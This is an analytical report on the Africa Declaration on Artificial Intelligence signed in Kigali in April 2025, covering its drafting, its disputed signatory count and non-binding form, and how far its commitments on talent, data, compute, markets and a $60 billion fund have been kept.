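# The Africa Declaration on Artificial Intelligence: What the 2025 Kigali Text Says and Commits Its Signatories To

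## Where the Declaration came from, who signed it and what kind of document it is

The Africa Declaration on Artificial Intelligence (the Declaration) is a statement of principles and commitments on artificial intelligence (AI) that African ministers and officials signed in Kigali, the capital of Rwanda, on 4 April 2025. They committed to train specialists, share data, build computing capacity, back African AI companies, raise money and bring national rules closer together. The signatories were 52 states, the African Union (AU) and Smart Africa. The AU has 55 member states, and its executive body is the African Union Commission. Smart Africa is an alliance of African governments and private partners that promotes digital development, and Rwanda's president chairs its board. The English text is about 850 words long. Deneys' *A is for Africa embracing the AI revolution*, a commentary from a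 South African law firm, gives the length of the whole document as five pages, including the French version.

### The summit

The Declaration came at the end of the first Global AI Summit on Africa, held on 3 and 4 April 2025. Rwanda's Centre for the Fourth Industrial Revolution (C4IR Rwanda), a technology-policy centre linked to the World Economic Forum, hosted the summit with Rwanda's Ministry of ICT and Innovation, in partnership with the Forum. Rwanda's ICT minister, Paula Ingabire, had announced the summit at the Forum's January 2024 meeting in Davos. The organisers first planned it for October 2024 and then postponed it by half a year, according to Okolo and Raji's *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (2026).

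The summit's theme was "AI and Africa's Demographic Dividend: Reimagining Economic Opportunities for Africa's Workforce". A pre-summit brief, the Embassy of Rwanda in the USA's *Global AI Summit on Africa*, forecast 1,000 participants. C4IR Rwanda's *Global AI Summit on Africa 2025* (2025), the organiser's page, later reported more than 2,000 delegates of at least 97 nationalities. The programme listed a panel with Presidents Paul Kagame of Rwanda and Faure Gnassingbé of Togo, the chair of the AU Commission, and the head of the International Telecommunication Union, the UN's agency for communications technology. It also listed remarks by Bill Gates and by Sam Altman of OpenAI.

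The Declaration's preamble refers to the outcomes of three earlier intergovernmental meetings on AI, held at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, in Seoul in May 2024 and in Paris in February 2025. The Paris statement named the Kigali summit as a coming milestone, and its French text, which France's Gendarmerie nationale hosts, cites the AU's AI strategy among the work it builds on. African Business' *Africa forges own AI path at Kigali summit* (2025) reports that organisers presented the summit as the continent's chance to start working out its own approach to AI policy questions.

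### Who prepared the text

In *Milestone as Qhala launches Africa AI Declaration at Global Summit*, published in the Kenyan newspaper The Star, Etyang (2025) describes the Declaration as the joint effort of more than 50 countries, "facilitated" by Qhala (a Kenyan technology company founded in 2019), Smart Africa and C4IR Rwanda, with support from the Gates Foundation. "Facilitated" could mean anything from organising meetings to drafting the whole text, and Etyang does not say who wrote it. The Star credits the launch to Qhala, while *What the Africa Declaration on Artificial Intelligence means*, in Rwanda's main English-language daily, The New Times, reports that Crystal Rugege, the managing director of C4IR Rwanda, unveiled the text in Kigali. The two accounts are compatible, since Etyang names both organisations as facilitators.

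These organisations' involvement matters a little because parts of the text resemble work they were already doing. Smart Africa helped prepare the Declaration, which places a new continental body, the Africa AI Council, under Smart Africa's own steering committee. Qhala ran a workshop on regulatory sandboxes (schemes that let firms test products under a regulator's supervision with some rules relaxed) with Google and the African Continental Free Trade Area (AfCFTA), the agreement to lower trade barriers between African states. An AfCFTA sandbox is among the Declaration's commitments. The Gates Foundation's Africa director, Paulin Basinga, linked the Council to the foundation's newly announced AI Scaling Hubs, and the signatories promise regional "incubation and scaling hubs". None of this is improper, and a government short of staff may welcome a text that builds on funded programmes. The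 overlap may also explain why a short, mostly general document is specific in a few places.

### What the text contains

The document has three parts: a preamble, a section with three guiding principles and three objectives, and the commitments. AI Expo Africa's *Africa Declaration on Artificial Intelligence* reproduces the English version in full and credits C4IR Rwanda as its source.

The first principle, headed sovereignty, inclusivity and diversity, is that AI in Africa should benefit all African communities and fit the continent's priorities, values and cultures. The second calls for protection from harm and safeguards for privacy, transparency, human dignity and rights, and the environment. The third is that governments and companies should work together, within Africa and beyond it, to invest in African capabilities. The Declaration's objectives are to improve economic competitiveness,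 position Africa as "a global leader in ethical, trustworthy, and inclusive AI adoption", and develop and use AI responsibly.

The commitments follow in seven numbered groups: talent (3.1), data (3.2), compute infrastructure (3.3), market (3.4), investment (3.5), governance (3.6) and institutional cooperation (3.7). "Compute" means the chips, data centres and networks needed to train and run AI systems. The summit's programme also had seven themes, but the two lists only partly match. The Declaration has no headings for AI models or AI applications, which were separate themes at the summit, and it adds headings for investment and institutional cooperation.

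Much of the policy detail is in the documents with which the preamble aligns the Declaration and in two development plans that the signatories reaffirm.

- The AU's Continental AI Strategy is a plan for developing and governing AI across Africa, which the AU's Executive Council endorsed in Ghana in July 2024.
- Smart Africa's AI for Africa Blueprint, from 2021, is a guide for governments that are writing national AI strategies.
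- The AU Data Policy Framework, from 2022, is guidance on how governments should manage data and let it cross borders.
- The AU Convention on Cyber Security and Personal Data Protection, from 2014, is a treaty on electronic commerce, personal data and cybercrime.
- The UN's Global Digital Compact, from September 2024, is a set of shared goals on internet access, data and AI.
- Agenda 2063 is the AU's fifty-year development plan.
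- The UN Sustainable Development Goals are 17 targets for 2030, on matters from poverty to climate.

Only the Convention is a treaty, and it binds only the states that have ratified it. Okolo and Raji describe the Continental AI Strategy, which the Declaration refers to again in its governance commitments, as non-binding guidance that could prepare the ground for a binding instrument. The strategy's foreword fits that description. In the French edition, *Stratégie Continentale sur l'Intelligence Artificielle*, Amani Abou-Zeid, then the African Union commissioner responsible for infrastructure and energy, invites African countries to adopt the strategy and carry it out faster, but does not require them to.

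### Who signed

The number of signatories ought to be the easiest fact about the Declaration to establish, yet published figures run from "over 30" to 55.

AI Expo Africa reproduces a list of 54 names beneath the text: the AU, Smart Africa and 52 states. CIL (2025), the newsletter of the Centre for International Law in Singapore, gives the same breakdown, and Deneys also counts 52 countries. Some writers took all 54 names for countries, including Owili in *African countries agree on $60B AI development fund*, written for Kenya's public broadcaster. DDG's *The African Declaration on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), from a French law firm, counts 54 states and then adds the AU and Smart Africa. Others assumed that an AU declaration must have the support of every AU member. Matata, in *Africa's journey toward ethical AI adoption*, and Werner (2025), in *African Leaders Sign Landmark AI Declaration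 in Kigali, Pledge $60 Billion Fund*, both report that all 55 members endorsed it, but the list includes only 52 states.

The figure of 49 is harder to dismiss because it comes from Chinasa Okolo, an AI governance researcher who spoke at the summit. In *AI is not Africa's savior*, written for the Brookings Institution, Okolo (2025) counts 49 of the 55 AU members, the AU secretariat and Smart Africa. Her chapter with Raji gives the same number and cites C4IR Rwanda's copy of the Declaration for it. *The Environmental Cost of Digital Sovereignty* (2026), a study of the water and energy that national AI programmes consume, also gives 49 and cites only the Declaration itself. All three works may therefore rely on a single count, and none of them names the 49 members.

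Kenya's case suggests that there may have been an earlier list with fewer names. In the week after the summit, a columnist wrote in People Daily's *Why Kenya's decision not to sign Africa's AI Declaration is risky* that over 30 countries had signed but Kenya had not, although its prime cabinet secretary, Musalia Mudavadi, had led a delegation to Kigali. The column quotes Amos Kiptoo Kosgei, an official at Kenya's data protection office, who said that the country's position was "still undergoing inter-ministerial review". Kenya is on the list of 54, so if both the column and the list are right, it signed some time after the ceremony, and other states may have done the same. Late signings would explain a lower count early on, but the dates fit this explanation less well, because Etyang was already reporting 54 signatories on 10 April, while Okolo's 49 appeared in August. Fifty-two states is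 the best figure available because anyone can check it name by name.

The Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC), Tanzania and the Sahrawi Republic, which claims Western Sahara, are the only three of the AU's 55 members missing from the list. (The "Republic of the Congo", which is on the list, is the DRC's smaller neighbour, with its capital at Brazzaville.) The DRC and Tanzania are among the five most populous countries in Africa, so the missing members make up a larger share of the continent's population than of the AU's membership. No government or organiser has publicly explained any of the three absences. Tanzania seems to have taken part in the summit, since C4IR Rwanda lists Tanzania's education minister, Adolf Mkenda, among the event's "thought leaders".

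The Democratic Republic of the Congo's conflict with Rwanda, the host, may explain why Congo did not sign, but that is only a reasonable guess. Okolo writes that the conflict affected attendance at the summit. She noticed that major funders of African AI were missing, particularly European and North American development agencies, and that few AU staff had come apart from the Commission's chair and its commissioner for infrastructure and energy. Other rifts she mentions did not keep countries from signing. Burkina Faso, Mali and Niger, which had just left the West African bloc ECOWAS, are all listed as signatories, and so is Sudan, which was in the middle of a civil war.

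### Whether it binds anyone

The last lines of the Declaration read like the end of a treaty. The signatories are ministers and officials "duly authorized to that effect", a phrase treaty signatories use to attest that their governments have authorized them to sign. They sign "IN WITNESS WHEREOF", and the document is "DONE at Kigali". Much of the body uses "shall", which treaty drafters generally keep for binding obligations.

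Under the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which sets out most of the rules in this area, a written agreement between states can be a treaty whatever they call it, as long as they intend international law to govern it. The title "Declaration" therefore does not settle whether this document is a treaty. The best evidence of what the states intended is usually the text.

The Declaration is best read as a political commitment. It has no clauses on ratification (the step by which a state confirms, often through its parliament, that it accepts a treaty), entry into force, reporting or the settlement of disputes. No single omission would prevent the text from being binding, since states can agree to be bound by signature alone. But most of its obligations are also too loose for a court to apply, and its signatories include an alliance with private partners. Together, these features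 make it very hard to believe that 52 governments thought they were taking on legal duties. A state that ignores the Declaration risks only some embarrassment and perhaps a place in a shared project.

The preamble cites a binding treaty, the Convention on Cyber Security and Personal Data Protection, which AU leaders adopted in Malabo, Equatorial Guinea, in June 2014. The states that ratified it have duties they can breach. It has an article on disputes and makes the AU responsible for monitoring how states carry it out. The convention could take effect only after fifteen states had ratified it, and the fifteenth did so in 2023, almost nine years later. The Kigali organisers might have preferred a lighter form because nine years is a long time in AI and 52 governments were more likely to sign a text that committed them to little.

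*Delegates at the Global AI Summit on Africa signed the Africa Declaration*, an entry from the Swiss-based tracker Digital Policy Alert, classifies the document as a "bi- or plurilateral agreement" that governments adopted on 4 April 2025. The label is fair if "agreement" is read loosely. It shows that several governments took part, but not how far they bound themselves.

### From "we shall" to "we recognize"

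If the legal form is the same throughout, the strength of the promises is not. The signatories chose different verbs for different things.

| Wording | What it governs | What the signatories take on |
|---|---|---|
| "We shall" develop, establish, ensure, adopt or incorporate | Talent, data, compute and market (3.1 to 3.4) | To bring the thing about themselves |
| "We shall support", "we support", "we will promote" | National AI policies, a knowledge-sharing platform, regional cooperation (3.6) | To help or encourage |
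| "will be established" | The $60 billion Africa AI Fund (3.5) | Unclear, since the sentence has no actor |
| "We endorse" | The African AI Scientific Panel (3.1) and the Africa AI Council (3.7) | To approve a body, without promising to create it |
| "We recognize" | The Council's strategic role (3.7) | Nothing |

Oddly, the Declaration uses its firmest wording for results that no single signatory could deliver, such as computing infrastructure that serves every region of the continent. It makes a softer promise on national AI policy, to support "adopting" one, even though each government can do that on its own authority. A cynical explanation is that signatories find it easiest to promise things they can't be held to. The drafters may also have wanted strong wording where cooperation was most needed, and taken more care where a promise touched on national law.

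When Rugege presented the Declaration in Kigali, she spoke only of "ambitions to raise" the fund, as The New Times paraphrased her. This is much more accurate than the account in *The Environmental Cost of Digital Sovereignty*, which says the Declaration "established" the fund.

The Declaration's looseness drew comment from the start. The legal blog post lcbackerblog's *The Africa Declaration on Artificial Intelligence /La Déclaration Africaine sur l'Intelligence Artificielle* (2025) quotes Steve Mbego of CIO Africa, who called the document bold and comprehensive but also "very, very fluffy in parts". The post itself is more forgiving. It argues that a text agreed by so many states will naturally offer a bit of everything, and that it may still open a space in which they can develop AI without larger powers dominating the result. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Responsible AI in Africa*,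 from a non-profit whose staff attended the summit, similarly values the shared objectives, given how much African countries differ in their use of AI and their priorities. Both treat the Declaration as a beginning. Okolo does too, but warns that earlier AI declarations have shown little transparency about how governments would carry them out or what became of the money. Rugege also looked ahead to reporting when she closed the summit with the hope that "next time we meet, we are reporting on progress".

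### Four questions

A commitment can sound good at a summit without specifying what will be done, or by whom, clearly enough for anyone to check later whether it was kept. Four questions help to sort the commitments, and they apply to every one, from school curricula to data centres.

The "we" responsible for acting on the Declaration covers 52 governments, the African Union (AU) and an alliance, which have very different powers. For example, a ministry can change a syllabus but the AU cannot, and neither can lay a cable across a border alone.

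Fulfilling a commitment might require a building, a law, a budget line or a published data set. When the wording is as vague as "robust data governance mechanisms", which could mean any of these or none, the most one can do is say what a fair-minded reader would accept as fulfilling the commitment.

The Declaration sets no deadlines. Its only date is the date of signing, and the only later year in it is 2063, which appears in the title of the AU's development plan. Any timetable therefore has to come from what governments and institutions announced afterwards.

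The Declaration has no indicators or starting figures for measuring its effects, and the only quantity in it is $60 billion. Evidence of its effects therefore has to come from other sources, such as budgets, contracts, laws and machines that researchers can use. Even that evidence may not show that the Declaration caused a change, because a data centre that opens in 2026 might have been built without the document ministers signed in 2025.

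## Commitments on talent, data, computing and markets

### Talent (3.1)

The signatories promise a "pipeline of AI practitioners who can meet the needs of the continent". They intend to create it through AI lessons for young people at every level, university courses that teach internationally competitive skills, stronger PhD programmes with foreign partners, and public training in AI's benefits and risks. (They also endorse an African AI Scientific Panel, which would inform policymakers rather than teach.)

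Education ministries and universities would have to do nearly all of this. A ministry can add AI to the school syllabus fairly cheaply, but it then needs computers and teachers who understand the subject. Tredger (2026), in *Infrastructure fundamental for Africa to realise AI ambitions*, quotes Marie-Antoinette Rose Quatre, head of the African Peer Review Mechanism, an AU governance body, as saying that 57% of African schools have no computers. PhD programmes are slower to build because each student needs a supervisor, several years of funding and enough computing power to run experiments. A new syllabus would be fair evidence that a country had kept its promise on schools, as would a rise in completed AI doctorates for its promise on research.

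*Building Capacity for Artificial Intelligence in Africa* (Aryee, Davies and colleagues, 2025), a survey funded by Microsoft, is the closest thing to a baseline for the talent commitments. It collected 156 online responses from students, academics and other workers in five countries: Ghana (57.8%), Rwanda (17.5%), Namibia (15.6%), Kenya (5.2%) and Zambia (3.9%). The Kenyan and Zambian results therefore come from about eight and six people. The researchers recruited through university networks, so their respondents probably had better internet access and more interest in AI than most Africans do.

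Even this group had little practical experience. On a scale from 0 to 4, students averaged 1.43 for AI coursework or research and 0.98 for taking part in AI activities, which the researchers class as "occasionally". About half of all respondents said cost was an obstacle, nearly half did not know of any programmes they could join, and over a third had unreliable or expensive internet. When Aryee and colleagues asked what would make AI education more effective, 76% chose internships and industry partnerships, 69% better computing and laboratory facilities, and 68% scholarships or other financial aid. The Declaration's talent commitments are mostly about curricula and research, and do not mention internships or scholarships.

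The survey also gives some reason to doubt that better curricula will be enough. Its abstract says that most respondents who rated their AI courses "very relevant" to industry felt well prepared for jobs, but in the detailed results only 28% of that group agreed that they were prepared, while 22% disagreed and 41% were neutral.

Some of what the signatories want existed before they met, including the kind of international partnership the Declaration calls for. Rwanda agreed in 2011 to host a campus of the American university Carnegie Mellon, and the campus now offers a master's degree in AI engineering, according to the news site allAfrica. The signatories also seem to have overlooked a shortage of technical workers, such as electricians, that training AI practitioners would not fix. Most of the workers who install data centres in Africa come from abroad, according to the UN Development Programme's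 *Africa's AI Moment* (2025). The programme has announced training for local technical staff from 2026.

### Data (3.2)

The signatories promise a framework for African open data sets and open AI models, particularly in health, farming, education and climate. An open data set is one that anyone may download, use and share. With an open model, anyone may download and run the trained parameters, which are the numbers that determine how the model responds.

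The signatories also promise common formats, metadata, exchange protocols and encryption. If one country counts malaria cases by district and month, and its neighbour counts them by clinic and week, nobody can combine the two sets of records until the health ministries agree on a format and on metadata, the notes that explain what each column means and who collected the data. Exchange protocols are rules for how one computer requests records from another, and encryption scrambles the records so that only someone with the key can read them. This technology is decades old, and the difficulty is in persuading dozens of ministries to adopt the same standards and paying people to digitise paper records.

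The commitment on open data should be one of the easier ones to check, because an outsider can download any data set a government has opened. The AU could publish a common standard, but the national ministries and statistical offices that hold the records would have to release them.

The third data commitment is harder to reconcile with openness. In it, the signatories undertake "to safeguard African data" and to use intellectual property rights to secure "equitable benefits". If a ministry publishes an archive of crop photographs or recorded speech under an open licence, a large foreign company can train a product on it and sell it back to the country. The company may well benefit more from the archive than a local start-up, because it has more computing power. Chenayi Mutambasere, an economist who spoke to African Business about the summit, wanted governments to treat data as "a vital economic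 asset" and feared that its value might be lost without proper stewardship. She also welcomed Google's promise to build data sets in African languages. Both views are reasonable. Most AI systems serve Africa's more than 2,000 languages badly, and improving them requires someone to collect recordings.

Governments could avoid part of the problem. A licence might make a data set free for African researchers but require large foreign companies to pay, although the data would then no longer be open in the usual sense. For medical records, hospitals could use federated learning, in which each hospital trains a shared model on its own computers and sends out only the resulting adjustments to the model, not the records. This would not settle who owns the finished model or whether the patients, the hospital or the ministry should share in any income from it, and the signatories left those questions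 open.

Rwanda's health ministry, for example, launched a Health Intelligence Centre at about the time of the summit. According to allAfrica, the centre tracks disease using real-time data from communities and health facilities. Researchers elsewhere in Africa would find such data very useful, but a responsible ministry would not publish it without restrictions.

### Computing (3.3)

The computing commitments are the most expensive of the four groups. The signatories promise every region "distributed sovereign compute infrastructure", where "distributed" presumably means spread over several sites. They also promise universities, research centres and start-ups affordable high-performance computing, which uses many processors together on one task. Regional data centres are to be built on a fast continental network with a "minimal carbon footprint". Private companies will probably build most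 of this infrastructure, while governments can contribute land, permits, electricity and contracts.

The signatories are starting with very little data-centre capacity. Africa Confidential's *Data centre boom hits power shortages* (2026) puts Africa's share of the world total at 0.6%. *Artificial Intelligence as Game Changer in Cybersecurity* (2026) puts it at under 1%, though the continent has 18% of the world's people. Agbeyangi and Lukose (2026), in *Mapping the Artificial Intelligence Divide in Africa*, cite industry listings that show about 256 data centres in Africa, compared with 540 in the United Kingdom. South Africa, Nigeria, Kenya, Morocco and Egypt have 138 of the 256.

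Most of those buildings were not designed for AI, which needs large numbers of graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that train and run AI models. *The Environmental Cost of Digital Sovereignty* gives Africa roughly 15,000 GPUs and India's national programme 34,381. The African figure deserves some caution because it has no source and one company's order could account for most of it.

#### The Cassava–NVIDIA data centres

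That company is Cassava Technologies, founded by the Zimbabwean billionaire Strive Masiyiwa. Its agreement with the American chipmaker Nvidia was public by 26 March 2025, nine days before the ministers signed in Kigali. NTU's *Nvidia and Zimbabwean billionaire to boost African AI capacity* (2025) reports that the plan at the time was for a first cluster in South Africa by June 2025, followed by Egypt, Kenya, Morocco and Nigeria.

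The first site ran late. Masiyiwa said in November 2025 that Cassava had bought 12,000 GPUs for the five sites and was installing some near Cape Town, which was to get about 3,000, according to Brainstorm's *Bringing AI to Africa* (2025). A year later, Tredger reports, Cassava executive Boyd Chislett said that a Cape Town site had recently launched with 2,000 GPUs, adding, "However, that's not enough." *Cassava reportedly seeks up to $1bn for Nvidia chips for African AI* (Popa, 2026) says, citing Bloomberg, that the site is already full and that Cassava is seeking up to $1 billion, mostly for more GPUs. It is odd that Cassava needs so much money for chips a year after buying 12,000. Perhaps Masiyiwa was counting orders that Cassava had not yet paid for.

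In March 2026, expansion to the other four countries was still only planned, according to Cassava Technologies' *Cassava scales African AI Infrastructure with NVIDIA-Powered AI Factories*. Egypt has since moved furthest. In September 2026, Cassava, Vodafone Business and the Egyptian engineering group Elsewedy Electric announced a data centre there, with 20 megawatts (MW) of capacity planned within three years and 200 MW eventually. The partners did not name a site or say how many GPUs it would have, according to tech.africa's *Egypt's first AI data centre targets 20 MW and $1bn*.

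Other companies are building too. *Local AI cloud project puts over 400 Nvidia GPUs to work* (Moyo, 2026) describes a separate South African service, and *NVIDIA Confirms Morocco in Two African AI Compute Projects* (Whitehead, 2026) describes plans for a 500 MW site near Casablanca. Cassava's plan covers five countries across North, Southern, East and West Africa but none in Central Africa, so even the full plan would fall short of "all regions". The plan predates the Declaration, so the signatories appear to have endorsed something already under way.

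#### Whether foreign chips can be sovereign

The signatories did not define "sovereign", a word that technology companies now use to sell their products. An issue brief from Stanford HAI, Stanford University's AI policy institute, surveys the "sovereignty" products that Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, Amazon and OpenAI offer governments. A paper from Oxford and Aalto universities, which a Chinese site reposted as *人工智能计算主权* ("AI compute sovereignty"), takes a more useful approach. It distinguishes between how much computing power a country has on its territory, the nationality of the companies that own the data centres, and the nationality of the companies that make the chips.

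Cassava's Cape Town site is in Africa, but whether it is African-owned is a little less certain. Cassava calls itself a company "of African heritage", which describes its origins rather than its shareholders, and it is now seeking money in the United States and the Middle East. The chips are American, but few countries could meet a requirement to use domestically made chips.

African ownership of a data centre reduces American control over it, even if the chips are foreign. The United States can restrict exports of advanced chips, so Cassava would need its permission for every new shipment. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and Nie, 2025), a review of 775 data-centre projects outside the United States, describes a second kind of leverage. Where an American company runs a data centre abroad, Washington can use that company to regulate chips that are already installed. An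 African operator largely removes this second kind of control but not the first. The Cape Town site is therefore sovereign in a limited but real sense, at least for South Africa. A health ministry in Chad that rented GPUs there would still be sending its data to another country, much as if it rented them in France.

#### Affordable access

Universities and start-ups may not be able to afford to use a data centre in Cape Town, even if it is full. Brainstorm cites a survey by Zindi, a network of 11,000 African data scientists, in which 1% had GPUs on site and 4% could pay for GPUs in the cloud. Those 4% could spend only $1,000 a month, enough for two hours a day on outdated chips. The other 95% worked on laptops without GPUs or with a Google cloud service. Under its timbuktoo programme, UNDP is setting up small shared computing centres for start-ups and universities. These come closer to this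 promise than a commercial data centre does. The hourly price a university pays and how long it waits for a turn would be a good test of whether the promise is being met.

The continental network's cables are further along than the coordination needed to make them work as one system. Cassava alone has 116,000 km of fibre in Africa. Ziaad Suleman, who runs its South African business, told the Cape Town conference that no single mechanism connects the continent's networks, computing and policies, and that efforts remain "siloed".

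#### The carbon footprint

A data centre's carbon emissions depend mainly on the source of its electricity. *The Environmental Cost of Digital Sovereignty* calculates these emissions for a hypothetical cluster of 1,024 GPUs in 128 servers. It assumes that the servers run at peak power all year and that cooling and other overheads add 80% to their electricity use.

| Step | Kenya | Bangladesh |
|---|---|---|
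| Servers (128 × 10.2 kW) | 1.31 MW | 1.31 MW |
| With cooling and overheads (× 1.8) | 2.35 MW | 2.35 MW |
| Electricity in a year (× 8,760 hours) | 20,587 MWh | 20,587 MWh |
| Carbon dioxide per kWh from the grid | 95.4 g | 696.1 g |
| Carbon dioxide in a year | 1,964 tonnes | 14,330 tonnes |

The same work emits 7.3 times as much in Bangladesh, because Kenya gets about 90% of its electricity from clean sources, mostly geothermal, and Bangladesh burns gas and coal. Better cooling would lower both totals without changing the ratio. The estimate uses the average for each grid, but if Kenya has no clean power to spare, the extra electricity might come from a much dirtier plant or from diesel generators. A company that cared only about carbon would rent its GPUs in Sweden, where the same cluster would emit 412 tonnes.

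The chips are going to other countries before Kenya. The study lists South Africa and Egypt among countries that are short of water and whose grids emit at least 400 g per kWh. At 400 g, the hypothetical cluster would emit about 8,200 tonnes a year, over four times the Kenyan figure. The best-known attempt to use Kenya's geothermal power for AI, a $1 billion data centre that Microsoft and the Emirati company G42 announced in May 2024, will probably not go ahead. President William Ruto blamed a lack of generating capacity, according to Semafor's *Energy shortfall 'problem' scuppers Kenya's $1B Microsoft data center* (2026).

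### Markets (3.4)

The market commitments are meant to help African AI companies find customers, get funding and grow. The signatories promise regional hubs to help companies start and expand, an "Africa-first" approach to government purchasing, AI research centres and two sandboxes. They also want to use the African Continental Free Trade Area (AfCFTA) to help companies sell across borders.

The clearest example of a hub is the Rwanda AI Scaling Hub, which Rwanda's ICT minister and the Gates Foundation signed an agreement to create at the Kigali summit. The foundation pledged $7.5 million over three years. The hub will look for promising AI tools in health, farming and education and help them reach more people. allAfrica cites minoHealth, a Ghanaian company whose software reads X-rays and other medical images, as an example of the work the hub might repeat in East Africa. At $2.5 million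 a year, the hub can support a few such projects, but it will not supply the capital a growing company needs. The two parties must have negotiated the deal before anyone signed the Declaration, so it would very likely have gone ahead without the Declaration.

"Africa-first" purchasing has more potential, since governments are likely to be among the biggest buyers of AI in Africa. It would also need changes to national law. Tender rules usually require officials to judge all bidders by the same published criteria. If officials favoured an African company merely because ministers had signed a declaration, a losing bidder could challenge the contract in court. The law or its regulations would have to authorise the preference and set its size. With a 10% margin, for instance, an African bid of $1.08 million would beat an equally good foreign bid of $1 million.

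Lawmakers would also have to define an African company, which is difficult. Cassava, for example, runs its own data centre but fills it with American chips, and it sells access to what it calls "the world's leading AI tools". A rule based on ownership would probably count its bid as African, but a rule based on where the value was added might not. Existing preferences, where countries have them, tend to favour a country's own companies, so a continental rule would require Kenya to give a Senegalese bidder an advantage that it now reserves for Kenyans. Where a foreign lender pays for a project, the lender's own purchasing rules may apply. Anyone can check whether a country has changed its law, but judging whether the change did any good would require knowing what share of AI contracts African companies won and how much extra the government paid.

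The signatories list "an African AI innovation sandbox" separately from the AfCFTA regulatory sandbox. The innovation sandbox is probably a place to try out products with shared data and computing power. The regulatory sandbox faces a legal obstacle, because banks and medical software are licensed by national regulators rather than the AfCFTA, and only those regulators can relax their own rules. A company like minoHealth would benefit if Nigeria's regulator accepted the results of a trial that Ghana's had supervised, and an AfCFTA sandbox could be a way to arrange this. Rwanda was already running its own sandboxes, which its ICT minister described at the summit as a way to "test and learn".

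### Whether electricity and basic services should come first

Some critics think governments should not spend on AI at all while so many people lack the basics. Menzi Ndhlovu, a political and economic analyst in Cape Town, asked in African Business whether Africa had the capacity for AI when it was still short of telephone and electricity infrastructure. Almost 600 million Africans have no electricity. Okolo likewise warns governments not to let enthusiasm for AI distract them from development needs unrelated to it.

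But she also argues that a country that wants to take part in AI has to invest in electricity, telecommunications and education, and that its people will benefit from all three even if the AI boom fades. UNDP goes further and argues that AI "pulls infrastructure forward", because roads, power and internet connections become more attractive to investors once they serve a digital economy.

According to Reuters' *AI could lift Sub-Saharan Africa economy 4% if power, internet improve* (2026), a July 2026 International Monetary Fund paper estimates that AI could add about 4% to Sub-Saharan Africa's economy over a decade if electricity, internet access and digital skills improve, and perhaps almost nothing if they don't. The estimate supports putting these basics first, but it also implies that they are worth more in a country that can use AI.

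UNDP's argument depends on who pays for the new power supply and who gets to use it. A data centre that finances a power station and a transmission line could bring electricity to towns along the route. In South Africa, however, operators are building solar plants for their own use because the grid can't carry the load. This spares other customers but does little for people without a connection. In Kenya, the government might even have ended up paying. The Microsoft project stalled partly because the company wanted the government to guarantee annual payments for capacity, the technology site Tom's Hardware reports, and Ruto said that running the site would require Kenya to "switch off half the country".

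When governments grant land and permits, they can, for example, require a data centre to add more power than it uses or to pay for lines that also serve households. The Declaration's computing commitments include no such condition, and the text does not mention electricity.

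## The $60 billion fund and the Africa AI Council

The declaration's commitments on investment (3.5) open with the words "A $60 billion Africa AI Fund will be established". The fund is to draw capital from public, private and philanthropic sources and spend it on AI infrastructure, the growth of African AI companies, the training of practitioners, and research within Africa. This fund and the Africa AI Council (3.7) are the easiest commitments to check, because they require only finding out whether the fund has money and the council has members.

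### A fund without contributors

The declaration's two sentences on the fund don't name any contributors, their shares, a date or an institution to hold the money. They also don't make clear what the $60 billion measures. They refer to "leveraging" capital and "catalytic investment", terms that development banks use when a small amount of public money is meant to attract a larger amount of private money. The $60 billion could therefore be the combined total, in which case governments would have to find $12 billion if each of their dollars drew in four from elsewhere. It could also be the fund's own money to invest, which would be far more ambitious.

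No government promised any amount in the Declaration, but journalists often made the commitment sound firmer than it was. News Ghana's *Africa's US$60 Billion AI Dream Confronts Governance Reality* (2026) reports that African leaders "pledged to mobilize" the money, and refers to governments that "promised AI billions". Khoza (2025), in *Africa plans to establish a $60 billion AI fund*, kept closer to the text and wrote that the fund was "set to be established". The New Times was closer still, reporting Rugege's "ambitions to raise" it. The distinction matters because outsiders can catch a country that doesn't pay a sum it pledged, but not one that only stated an ambition to raise it.

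Sixty billion dollars is more than five times what the African Development Fund raised in December 2025. That fund, through which the African Development Bank (AfDB) lends on easy terms to 37 low-income countries, raised $11 billion, the most in its 53-year history, according to Semafor's *African Development Bank raises record $11 billion for key fund* (2025). It already had a bank to run it and a long record of lending. As a rough guide to scale, an equal split of the $60 billion among the 52 signatory states, which nobody has proposed, would give each about $1.15 billion, more than the GDP of São Tomé and Príncipe in 2024.

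Twenty-three African countries contributed to that round, 19 of them for the first time, so African governments will put money into a shared fund when they know who manages it and what it does. But they don't have much to spare. Average public debt was 66% of GDP in 2024, and more than 20 countries were in debt distress or at high risk of it, according to AfDB figures cited by News Ghana.

Private investors have more money, and $60 billion is not an outlandish sum for the largest of them. Microsoft has committed $50 billion by 2030 to AI infrastructure and access in emerging markets worldwide, according to TechTrendsKE's *The African Union Turns to Google on AI as Global Investment Accelerates*. But a company that builds its own data centres has little reason to route its money through an African fund. Start-ups couldn't absorb much of the money soon either. African start-ups raised a little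 over $200 million in AI-related funding in two years, according to News Ghana, so most of a $60 billion fund would probably have to go into data centres, cables and power.

In January 2026, nine months after the summit, News Ghana described the fund as "largely on paper". It recalled comments that two officials had made in May 2025. One, from Senegal's digital ministry, expected nothing concrete before the next AU summit and complained of a lack of transparency about how the fund would be governed. The other, from Morocco, was encouraged that the fund had at least been costed. But the signatories gave only a total of $60 billion, without dividing it among the fund's four uses or explaining how they arrived at it.

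News Ghana's account of the fund is consistent with the text, though it makes mistakes elsewhere, such as counting the Democratic Republic of the Congo as a signatory. Since then, no government or institution appears to have announced a contribution, a host or an opening date for the fund.

### Other people's funds

Several organisations have meanwhile started or proposed smaller schemes with similar aims. The most developed is the AI 10 Billion Initiative, which AfDB and the UN Development Programme (UNDP) launched at a forum in Nairobi in February 2026. They want to mobilise up to $10 billion by 2035 for start-ups, regional data infrastructure, policy and skills, according to *AfDB and UNDP Launch $10 Billion Initiative to Drive AI Adoption* (Onyeagoro, 2026). These uses overlap heavily with the four uses of the Kigali fund.

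The initiative is better understood as a way to direct existing money than as a fund in itself. UNDP (2026) said in October that the partners will first analyse where AI could raise a country's productivity, then prepare projects for financing, and finally bring governments and investors together to fund them. They will begin with five countries and plan to reach twenty by the end of 2027. UNDP speaks of "orchestrating" $1 billion a year because it believes governments, development banks and private investors already have the capital.

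The partners' job forecasts deserve some caution. In February they forecast up to 40 million new jobs by 2035. By October they said the initiative "can contribute" to 25 million, and UNDP did not explain the change. Ten billion dollars spread over 25 million jobs is $400 a job, so the initiative could only be one of many causes of those jobs.

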